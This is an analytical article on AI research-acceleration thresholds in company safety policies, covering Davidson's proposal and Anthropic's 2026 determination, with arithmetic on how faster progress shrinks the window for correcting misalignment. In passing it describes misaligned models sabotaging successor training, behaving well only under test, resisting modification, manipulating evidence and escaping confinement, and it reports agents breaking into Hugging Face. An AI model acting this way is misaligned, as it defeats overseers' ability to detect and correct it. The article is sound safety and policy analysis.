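# AI research acceleration thresholds and the time left to correct misalignment

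## Research acceleration thresholds and the time available to correct misalignment

A research acceleration threshold is a stated level of AI-driven speed-up or automation of AI research at which a developer must add safeguards. Several companies that build the most capable AI systems include one in their published safety policies, usually beside thresholds for biological weapons and hacking. Weapons and hacking thresholds mark abilities that could hurt people soon after someone uses them. Faster research does not injure anyone directly. One reason to set a threshold for it is that it leaves developers less time to notice and correct misalignment before AI systems become too capable to correct safely. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

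### Capability thresholds

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted". A threshold can be based on the computing power used to train a model, the estimated probability and size of a harm, or an outcome that society could not tolerate. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which specify something a model can do. The Forum concedes that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, but it is easier to measure than risk itself and tracks danger better than computing power does. According to the brief, developers set thresholds in advance because safeguards against severe harms can take significant resources and time to build.

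*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and found capability thresholds in nine. When a model approaches a threshold, the developer must better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and control its use more tightly. Eight of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting development.

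Some of the thresholds METR collected are directly connected to harm. In OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity is to automate an entire attack against reasonably hardened targets. In both cases, the model's output is either harmful itself or a working part of something harmful. A developer can respond by training the model to refuse or by restricting who may use it.

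AI research would cause injury indirectly, through a later system that it helps to build. Amazon's policy, in the version that METR quotes, sets its threshold at AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models, on the grounds that such AI could speed up work on models with greater weapons and hacking abilities. Meta treats automated AI research as an enabling capability rather than a threat in its own right, and its evaluators must account for it when they judge how dangerous a model could become in other respects. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. Finishing two years of research in one year would not by itself be such an incident.

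In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. METR nevertheless thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Risk can also stay low after a model crosses a weapons threshold, if good safeguards stand between the model and its users. With research acceleration, risk can be low even before anyone adds a safeguard, because the model that crosses the threshold need not be the dangerous one.

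### Automation and acceleration

Discussions of these thresholds often conflate AI R&D automation with acceleration, although the two can diverge. AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI may do any part of this, from suggesting a hypothesis to carrying out the whole sequence. Acceleration is the effect on progress, measured by the speed-up factor, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in an earlier baseline period.

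A developer can automate much of its work and gain much less speed, because experiments still need chips and new tools take time to fit into an organisation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives a rough conversion between research labour and the speed of AI progress. She treats overall capability as the product of training compute and research improvements that make each unit of compute go further. If only the improvements speed up, they must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double; allowing for uncertainty, she works with 2 to 3. Finding improvements takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in improvements, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the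 easy discoveries sooner, so she raises the figure to about 10, while calling it very uncertain. On her assumptions, a company whose staff get ten times as much done may be advancing only twice as fast, so reports of staff productivity greatly overstate how quickly dangerous capability is approaching.

AI can also accelerate research before fully automating it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for addressing full automation but overlooking a large speed-up on the way there. By November there was an example. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as quickly as a year earlier, while human researchers stayed in control and used AI largely as an assistant.

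Not every acceleration comes from AI doing research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. It credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress whether people or AI invented it. Attribution means working out how much of a speed-up is due to AI doing research rather than to more computing power or staff.

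The cause of faster progress matters less for the argument about lost time. A doubling in the pace of progress brings dangerous capability closer just as fast whether it comes from new chips or from AI systems doing research. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, accepts something like this when he says that many of his proposed protections may still be needed if progress speeds up for another reason. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next, since AI that improves AI could speed up progress again.

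### The argument from lost time

Correcting misalignment takes calendar time. In each correction cycle, someone notices that a model has done something its developers did not intend and works out why. The developers then change the training or the conditions under which the model operates, and test whether the behaviour has gone or has only become harder to see. Computers can speed up parts of this, but other parts depend on people reading evidence, disagreeing about it and getting an organisation to decide.

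Chan and colleagues point out that people and institutions may not respond faster when AI progress speeds up, and that it already takes years to understand a new technology's effects and develop a response. Davidson gives examples from inside a company. Outside reviewers may need a quicker process for approving important decisions. Staff have less time to explore a new model for dangers nobody thought to test for, and whistleblowers may have too little time to speak up if the company breaks its own policy.

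A further assumption is that correction becomes unsafe or stops working once systems are capable enough. Such a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, or it might resist being changed. The correction window is the calendar time between when misalignment could first be noticed and when systems become too capable to correct safely. The window closes at a certain level of capability, so its closing date depends on the pace of progress and could shift considerably. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress, at the current rate, into months.

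If the time available to correct misalignment shrinks and each correction cycle takes as long as before, fewer cycles fit. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made a similar point in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", though his remark covers all such risks, not only misalignment. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up.

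A small piece of arithmetic gives the size of the effect. The formula and the numbers are an illustration and come from no company or published paper. Let G be the distance, in months of baseline progress, between the point where misalignment could first be noticed and the point where safe correction ends. A month of baseline progress is the amount of capability gained per month at the earlier pace. Let s be the speed-up factor. The window in calendar months is then

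W = G/s

Suppose G is 24 months and a correction cycle takes six months, so four cycles fit at the baseline pace. The table shows how many cycles fit as capabilities progress speeds up, first if the whole cycle stays at six months, and then if half of it (three months) shrinks in proportion to the speedup.

| Speed-up factor (s) | Window (W) | Cycles that fit, whole cycle fixed | Cycles that fit, half the cycle fixed |
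|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 months | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 0.8 | 1.3 |

A result of 0.8 means that systems pass the point of safe correction before the developer has finished checking its first fix. In the half-fixed case, a cycle lasts 3 + 3/s months, or 4.5 months at a twofold speed-up and 3.6 at a fivefold one. Faster work on half of the cycle therefore helps, but only to a limited extent, because the three fixed months take up a growing share of the shrinking window. A full cycle no longer fits in the window above a speed-up of 4 if the whole cycle is fixed, or above 7 if half of it is.

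If every part of the correction cycle sped up as much as capabilities did, four cycles would fit at any pace and the argument would fail. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the cycle is hard to speed up.

Chan and colleagues give reasons why AI could shorten the correction cycle. Automating routine work frees researchers for oversight. AI systems leave extensive logs, and developers can monitor them continuously in a way that would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. AI may also help to build better oversight tools. But the same paper also lists factors that work against this. Automated researchers produce more code and more decisions to review, while the human reviewers may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. Developers may spend the time saved by automation on capabilities. Safety work may also be harder to speed up than capabilities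 work because it is harder to measure, particularly when a model hides its misbehaviour. In the worst case, the correction cycle gets longer as progress gets faster, and even the figures in the fixed-cycle column are too optimistic. How much AI speeds up alignment research in practice is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

The value of G matters just as much, and nobody knows it. A fivefold speed-up would still leave room for four six-month cycles if G is 120 months, but if G is 6 months, only one would fit even at the old pace. Acceleration makes the most difference between these extremes, where the baseline pace allows enough attempts and the faster pace does not. Someone who expects developers to be able to correct AI systems at any level of capability will deny that G exists, so this argument gives them no reason to have a threshold.

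The formula also holds s constant. If progress runs at twice the baseline pace for the first half of the distance and five times for the second, the window lasts 8.4 months (6 plus 2.4), compared with 12 at a steady twofold pace. Late detection also uses up more of the distance when progress is faster. If a problem goes undetected for three calendar months during a twofold speed-up, research advances by six months of baseline progress, a quarter of the whole distance in the example.

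### Other reasons for a threshold

A company might set a research acceleration threshold for reasons that have little to do with correction time, such as the risk of sabotage. A model that writes training code and runs experiments could influence its successors, and Davidson describes misaligned AI "poisoning" the development process so that future systems are misaligned too. He says this danger begins well before AI significantly accelerates anything. Chan and colleagues propose that companies count incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments. A threshold designed around sabotage would depend on how much work a developer hands to AI without effective review, so even a company making slow progress could cross it.

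Another reason is theft, since a model that speeds up research would do the same for whoever copied its weights. Davidson wants security strong enough to keep out a well-resourced state. On this view, the risk depends on what someone else could do with the model, regardless of the developer's own pace or whether the developer uses the model for research at all.

A third concern is concentrated power. Davidson warns that a company could control an AI workforce with more cognitive output than millions of top human experts, and could use that workforce to gain illegitimate power even if it had developed the AI safely. Chan and colleagues add that if a company needed far fewer researchers, a handful of people would make its decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. Correcting misalignment would not reduce this risk, since someone seizing power would want a reliably obedient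 workforce.

Amazon's stated reason, the faster arrival of models with weapons and hacking abilities, is closer to the argument from lost time. The Frontier Model Forum's point about lead time applies here, because if safeguards against a biological threat take a year to prepare, faster progress leaves less time to finish them before the threat arrives. The calculation is the same as for misalignment, except that the distance is to dangerous abilities and the task is preparing safeguards. A company could hold this view without worrying about misalignment.

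These reasons are compatible, and Davidson accepts most of them. They can also reinforce one another, since a model that sabotages tests delays detection and leaves less time for correction. But they lead to different thresholds. If the danger is too little time to correct misalignment, the threshold should be based on the pace of progress, whatever its cause. A threshold for sabotage should be based on how much work AI does unsupervised, and one for theft on what the weights would be worth to an outsider. A threshold for concentrated power would be based on how few people a company needs to make its most important decisions.

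### Two questions for each company's threshold

To identify what a threshold is for, it helps to compare the company's stated reason for it with the safeguards it requires, which may lengthen the correction window or address something else. A policy may cite rapid progress as the danger but require only better security, in which case the company has promised nothing that would give its researchers more time.

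Two of Davidson's proposed safeguards, a pause and a speed limit, would lengthen the window by lowering the speed-up factor. The speed limit is a commitment not to improve capabilities faster than the company's current processes can safely handle, with an exception for a company that would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. He also suggests, with less confidence, that companies devote more than twice as much of their internal computing power for running models to alignment as to capabilities. This could shorten each correction cycle, so it belongs with the measures that address lost time. It would not change the window's length unless it slowed capabilities work.

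Security against theft and monitoring against sabotage mainly address other dangers, though each can have some effect on the time available to correct misalignment. Davidson wants strong security because the world may need to pause AI development, for instance if nobody can find an alignment method that keeps working as systems grow more capable. An incautious state with stolen weights could make such a pause extremely difficult to coordinate. On this account, security preserves the option of gaining time through a pause but doesn't add time by itself. Monitoring can help people notice a problem sooner, which leaves more time to fix it.

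Whether outside oversight gives more time to correct misalignment depends on the reviewer's power. Davidson wants a responsible third party to sign off on high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. A reviewer who can refuse that decision can slow progress. One who can only publish an opinion gives the company and the public better information, but this adds no time unless somebody acts on it.

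## Tom Davidson's threefold threshold and its early warnings

Davidson published his proposal on 24 March 2025 and called it a "rough research note", but most of it is older. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the transcript of a talk he gave in September 2023, contains both of his warning signs and six of his seven protective measures. The slides for the talk, *AI accelerating AI progress*, put the danger threshold at a speed-up of at least three times.

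Davidson designed his proposal for use in responsible scaling policies, the kind of company safety policy that METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes. He wanted these policies to cover AI that speeds up AI research.

Davidson compares progress with the pace of 2020–23 because that was the recent past when he gave the talk. A company applying his test today would compare itself with a period that ended three years ago, and the speed-up it measured would include the effect of the reasoning models that Epoch AI credited with much of the recent acceleration.

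### The danger line

A company reaches Davidson's threshold when it has AI that could make its software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress covers every source of AI progress except additional computing power. It includes better training algorithms and data, as well as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools and carry out long tasks).

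His example uses the amount of compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose better software used to halve that amount every 12 months. At three times the pace it halves every 4 months, so there are three halvings in a year and the requirement falls to ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth. A company that kept its training compute constant could therefore train as if it had eight times as much. If software progress runs at k times the old pace for t months, the gain is

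2^(kt/12)

An eightfold gain takes 36 months at the old pace, 18 months at double the pace and 12 months at triple. Davidson compares the tripled pace to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a single year without using more training compute. He thinks the real case would be much scarier, because the AI would already be extremely capable at the start.

Davidson has other reasons for choosing a threefold speed-up as the threshold. It would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. The eightfold figure counts only improvements in training algorithms, but prompting, scaffolding and running costs would also be improving three times as fast. Progress might also be considerably faster soon after anyone observed the tripling.

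These are good reasons to worry about a threefold speed-up, but they don't justify choosing three over two and a half or four. If lost time were the only danger, the natural way to choose a number would be to estimate how long a company needs to find and correct a misalignment problem, which Davidson does not attempt. In the talk, he was most worried about a tenfold speed-up, which would make training about 10,000 times more efficient in one year. He also described an extreme version of a view common among economists, that bottlenecks would limit any speed-up to two or three times however much research labour AI supplied. If that view is right, a company might reach his threefold threshold but never go far beyond it.

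Tripling the pace of software progress would not triple AI progress as a whole, because growth in computing power also contributes. Davidson guessed in 2023 that software had supplied about half of recent progress. If that is right and compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress would run at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1, or twice the old pace. This fits Cotra's later estimate that software progress would have to speed up 2.5 to 3 times to double overall progress. At Davidson's threshold, the 24-month correction window in the earlier example would shrink to 12 months. Anthropic later chose a similar threshold, two years of progress in one.

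### Two early warnings

Davidson wants companies to act before software progress triples. He thinks they should pause development if they see either of two warning signs, unless they already have the protective measures he proposes in place.

One early warning sign is that the pace of software progress has already doubled. A company meets this test if it makes three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI plausibly caused the speed-up. In Davidson's example, training requirements would fall eightfold within 18 months. He chose a period this long because a few lucky discoveries could double the pace for a short time. Companies would take the measurement every two months.

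Davidson expects the cause of a speed-up to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab". If it isn't, a company can survey its employees or run randomised trials that compare staff who have an AI tool with staff who don't. Both methods would also let outsiders check the company's judgement. A company that has seen three years of progress in 18 months should pause, at least while it investigates whether AI is responsible and whether progress will slow again.

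*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler test for automated research. An assessor would measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it, without having to show that AI caused the break. This test fits the argument from lost time better, because that argument does not depend on the cause.

Davidson's attribution requirement does have a practical use, because it permits a quicker version of the test. When AI is highly likely to be the cause, and not just a plausible one, he would trigger the warning once a year's worth of progress happens in six months. A shorter record is enough because luck is no longer a serious explanation. If the pace doubles and stays there, a company that has already run good trials can get the warning a year earlier.

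Both versions are slow to detect a sudden jump. Suppose a new model immediately triples a company's pace of progress, putting it past the danger line. The standard version triggers nine months later, when the previous 18 months contain 9 months of progress from before the jump and 27 months' worth from after it, for a total of 36. The quicker version triggers after three months at the new pace.

Davidson considered gradual acceleration more likely, but he found sudden acceleration particularly scary. To catch it, he added another warning sign, an evaluation of whether AI can carry out many AI research tasks autonomously. The evaluation does not need to predict the size of the speed-up, as long as an AI capable of tripling software progress would almost certainly pass. He suggests ten tasks, and a company might argue that an AI unable to do five of them could not accelerate progress significantly,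 even if it raised the pace by 50%. Testers should give the model the best available tools so that they don't underestimate it.

The first tests could be easy, and the company could add harder ones as models come close to passing. At some point the company would designate a "trigger" test and commit to pausing if a model passes it. If a model passed but the company believed it could not speed up research much, Davidson would let the company give a few employees access and measure the effect on their work. If the company decided to continue, it would review the decision every month for six months and set a new trigger test.

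A test of this kind is a leading indicator, so it can give a warning before any progress has been lost. Its weakness is that it can raise false alarms, because success on benchmarks does not always raise productivity in real work, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Davidson co-wrote. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. With AI doing that much, a basic ten-task test would probably no longer rule anything out, and a company would have to rely on harder tests and staff trials.

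### The protective measures

A pause would last until the company had suitable protections. Davidson lists seven, which he calls a "really brief sketch", and does not describe how a company would implement them. He considers the last four in the table somewhat less important than the first three.

| Measure | Main danger it addresses | Priority | Exception for less cautious rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
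| Security against states and the company's own AI | Theft, AI escaping control | Higher | No |
| Alignment, confinement and internal monitoring | Sabotage of future models | Higher | No |
| Outside sign-off on high-stakes decisions | Reckless speed, racing, abuse of power | Higher | No |
| Development speed limit | Lost time, racing | Lower | Yes |
| Governance in the public interest | Commercial pressure | Lower | No |
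| Better measurement and forecasts | Late warning | Lower | No |
| More inference compute for alignment than for capabilities | Lost time | Lower | Yes |

Security against theft would have to hold even after the company's own models became superhuman hackers. Alignment, monitoring and confinement, which Davidson calls boxing, should together rule out sabotage of later models. Boxing might include preventing AI from running code on large computing clusters. Davidson says ruling out sabotage would take protections significantly beyond those in use when he wrote.

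Outside sign-off lets a reviewer refuse a speed-up, and it can also gain time by making rivals less anxious. In the talk, Davidson imagined a US government agency checking whether OpenAI was about to advance dangerously quickly. Anthropic would then worry less about OpenAI surging ahead and have less reason to rush.

The speed limit is the measure that deals most directly with time. Each company would set and publish its own limit. Davidson had no strong view on the number, though he doubted in 2023 that any company was ready for a tenfold speed-up. A company could raise its limit as it got better at finding and reducing risks. For example, it might do so once it could run the same tests on each model in a week instead of a month.

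As Davidson describes it, the limit would be fairly easy to escape, since a company can replace its policy with one that sets a higher limit. Publishing the reasoning would at least expose the change to criticism. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Company leaders have also moved closer to the idea of limiting the pace. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

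Enforcing a speed limit requires an agreed measure of speed. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes that auditors check how companies use their compute. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of it on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, and regulators would adjust the shares after measuring how capabilities changed. The group acknowledges that with fixed shares, most of the extra time would come while capabilities are relatively low, although time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with alignment. A speed limit tied to a company's ability to manage risk could in principle become stricter as the danger grew.

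Davidson's compute rule covers only inference (running finished models) inside the company, not training, so a company could follow the rule and still put most of its total compute into training more capable models. This is the measure he is least sure about, and he calls its twofold minimum somewhat arbitrary. He thinks it might be better to insist on a high absolute level of alignment, and he recognises that alignment work can be hard to distinguish from other research. The AI Futures Project offers a possible answer to that last problem, which is to require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with some exceptions, so that any company using it for capabilities research would share the benefits with its competitors.

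The remaining two measures affect time indirectly. A company governed in the public interest could refuse a profitable acceleration that carried even a small risk of catastrophe. Better forecasts would include how fast a company could progress if it devoted everything to capabilities, or trained a model with ten times more compute. The company and regulators could then anticipate a speed-up before it happened.

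### Lost time, power and racing

Davidson said in a 2023 talk that he feared AI progress would accelerate just as existing alignment methods began to fail, for example because people could no longer understand what AI systems were doing. That would leave less time to correct misalignment. The pause he proposes, with no exception for competition, is consistent with this concern.

But he chose to measure software progress in large part because of a different concern, about competition between companies. When progress depends on more chips, companies have to wait for new hardware or raise money to buy it, and they can roughly judge a rival's progress from its stock of compute. Rapid software progress removes these delays and is hard for outsiders to see. A company might then rush because it suspects that a competitor is secretly pulling ahead. A speed-up from new chips could reduce the time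 left to correct misalignment just as much, but it would not count towards Davidson's threshold.

In the talk, he also said that even people unconcerned about misalignment should want precautions against a single company suddenly gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. His proposal is therefore partly about power, and it only partly supports the time explanation. His priorities in the table also suggest this, since the two measures most directly aimed at lost time, the speed limit and the compute rule, are both in his lower group.

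They are also the two that a company may abandon because of a rival. The compute rule's exception is like the speed limit's. A company can drop the rule if it declares that it is in a dire situation and demonstrably risks falling behind a less cautious developer that devotes a smaller share to alignment. (The compute rule also lapses if there is consensus that someone has found an alignment method that will keep working indefinitely.) The argument for these exceptions is that a careful company gains little by slowing down if a careless one reaches dangerous AI first. However, Davidson's own account of software progress makes it hard to show how fast a rival is moving. Unless outside reviewers can inspect both companies, each may sincerely believe that the exception applies to it.

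## Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one

Anthropic bases its threshold on the overall pace of AI progress, which the argument from lost time also depends on. The company meets the threshold when it makes as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two, and AI's own research work is a plausible cause of the speedup. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. By then, its safety policy no longer required it to stop development when safeguards were missing.

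### From automated junior staff to a doubled pace

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In March 2025, it separated its AI research thresholds into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher one required a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in how efficiently that compute is used. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic would add new security protections before releasing a model that reached either level.

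AI R&D-4 also required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely on that judgement alone.

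Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new threshold was for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. On Cotra's assumptions, progress doubles only when research labour increases about tenfold, so Anthropic would have crossed a productivity threshold much sooner.

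### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

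Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain overall. One year at double the pace has to match two such years, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples in that year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, doubling overall progress requires the same threefold speed-up in software that Davidson chose as his danger threshold.

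The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models. This can put the threshold much further away than the word "doubling" suggests. Suppose human researchers had invented a training method that raised the pace to 1.5 times its old level for three generations. AI would then have to push the pace to three times the old level to meet the threshold. By that point, a 24-month correction window would have shrunk to 8 months, rather than the 12 months left by a doubling of the old pace. This example is hypothetical, but the problem may be real, since Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that its 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

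The condition about further acceleration also narrows the test. If AI doubled the pace of progress and the pace then levelled off, Anthropic might not have met its threshold, even though it would have half as much time to correct misalignment. The condition makes more sense as a way to detect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

### The stated reason and the safeguards

Anthropic set the threshold largely because it worries that automated AI research could speed up capabilities until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Those threats are chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned AI. Anthropic also groups AI research with energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where fast progress could threaten international security or disrupt the global balance of power.

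The company's planned safeguards address a wider range of dangers than lost time.

| What Anthropic plans to do | Main danger it addresses | Effect on time for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue ambitious, unconventional security research | Theft by the best-resourced attackers | None directly |
| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs | Sabotage by staff or models | Earlier detection |
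| Assess alignment systematically, partly by studying models' internal workings | Misalignment | Earlier detection, better checks on fixes |
| Find more jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than its outside bug hunters can | Misuse | None directly |
| Publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews | Poor judgement by the company | None unless somebody acts on them |

Nothing in the table lowers the speed-up factor, and capabilities keep advancing between reports. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which at double the baseline pace allows six to twelve months of baseline progress. The August report covered models as of mid-July, and METR published its review on 5 November. If progress was about twice as fast as the baseline, Anthropic made more than seven months of baseline progress before the public could read an outside opinion.

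Anthropic recommends stronger measures in a separate list for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals from training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Since AI might do much of the research behind the risk assessment, the developer should also consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence. A rule like this could gain time, because a developer without a convincing argument would presumably have to wait until it had one. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

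### A threshold without a pledge to pause

Earlier versions of the policy did require Anthropic to wait. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed its commitment to pause independently in February 2026, and critics attacked the change when Anthropic went public, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

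If a threshold is meant to preserve time for correcting misalignment, a pause is the most direct way to do it, because researchers can keep diagnosing and fixing problems while capabilities stand still. In the earlier formula, a complete halt of p months lengthens the window from G/s to G/s + p. With a 24-month distance and a twofold speed-up, a three-month halt extends the window from 12 months to 15. Without the pledge, Anthropic would still look harder for problems after crossing the threshold, but the window would keep shrinking during the search.

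Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and responsible developers will lose their ability to do safety research. Amodei has since said that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a pause by Anthropic alone could delay dangerous AI worldwide by only a few months. This is a good argument against relying on one company's pledge to protect everyone, but a weaker one against Anthropic pausing to correct its own models, because a few months could be enough for most of a correction cycle.

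Anthropic remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. It has made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that competitors are taking similar precautions. Its unconditional promises at the research threshold are modest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety targets. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

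Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the company's original prospectus and identified using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

### From "not met" to "met"

For most of 2026, Anthropic judged itself to be below the threshold. Its system cards (the safety reports it publishes alongside new models) for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the unredacted version and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97,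 although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial for correcting misalignment. In the 24-month example, going from 1.97 to 2 shortens the window by less than a week. A company that treats 1.97 as below the threshold can comply with its policy while having almost none of the extra time that an earlier threshold would have given it.

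Anthropic then changed its position in successive versions of its prospectus, which Zinner compares. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had failed to do so in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says this version also warned that, by using AI to speed up research, Anthropic might develop models faster than it could develop, test and put in place the safety, alignment and security measures for them.

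In that warning, Anthropic makes the argument from lost time with direct knowledge of its own pace. Its admission about past accelerations makes the problem more serious, because a company cannot respond to a speed-up it has not noticed.

In the 2 November filing, Anthropic also disclosed that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control over frontier model development. It did not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new generations without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The change could gain time if it kept enough human work in the process to limit the pace of research. It would gain much less if people only had to approve finished work, which they could do quickly and without understanding it well.

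On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The next day, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The amendment also removed the statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

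As Zinner points out, these findings are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling, which is useful because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, particularly when they are secret. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR has said that redactions kept it from communicating forecasts for future models. The same secrecy would make it hard to tell whether a company had delayed a determination that its own forecasts already justified.

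The determination also may not have been early. In a study of Anthropic published five days before, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express. If that estimate is right, Anthropic had made about 25 months of baseline progress in the 13 months before its determination, slightly more than the full 24 months in the earlier example. Cotra had already concluded from the study that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

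### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Because the Index measures automation and not speed, it may not change if Claude helps people finish their own projects in half the time.

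The 26% might represent only a small speedup. As a rough calculation, if the Index measured shares of working time, Claude completed its 26% instantly, and people did the other 74% no faster than before, the same work would take 74% as long. Research labour would then be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as productive. That is far short of Cotra's tenfold and also well below a doubling, so any acceleration close to a doubling would have to come mostly from help with projects that people still lead.

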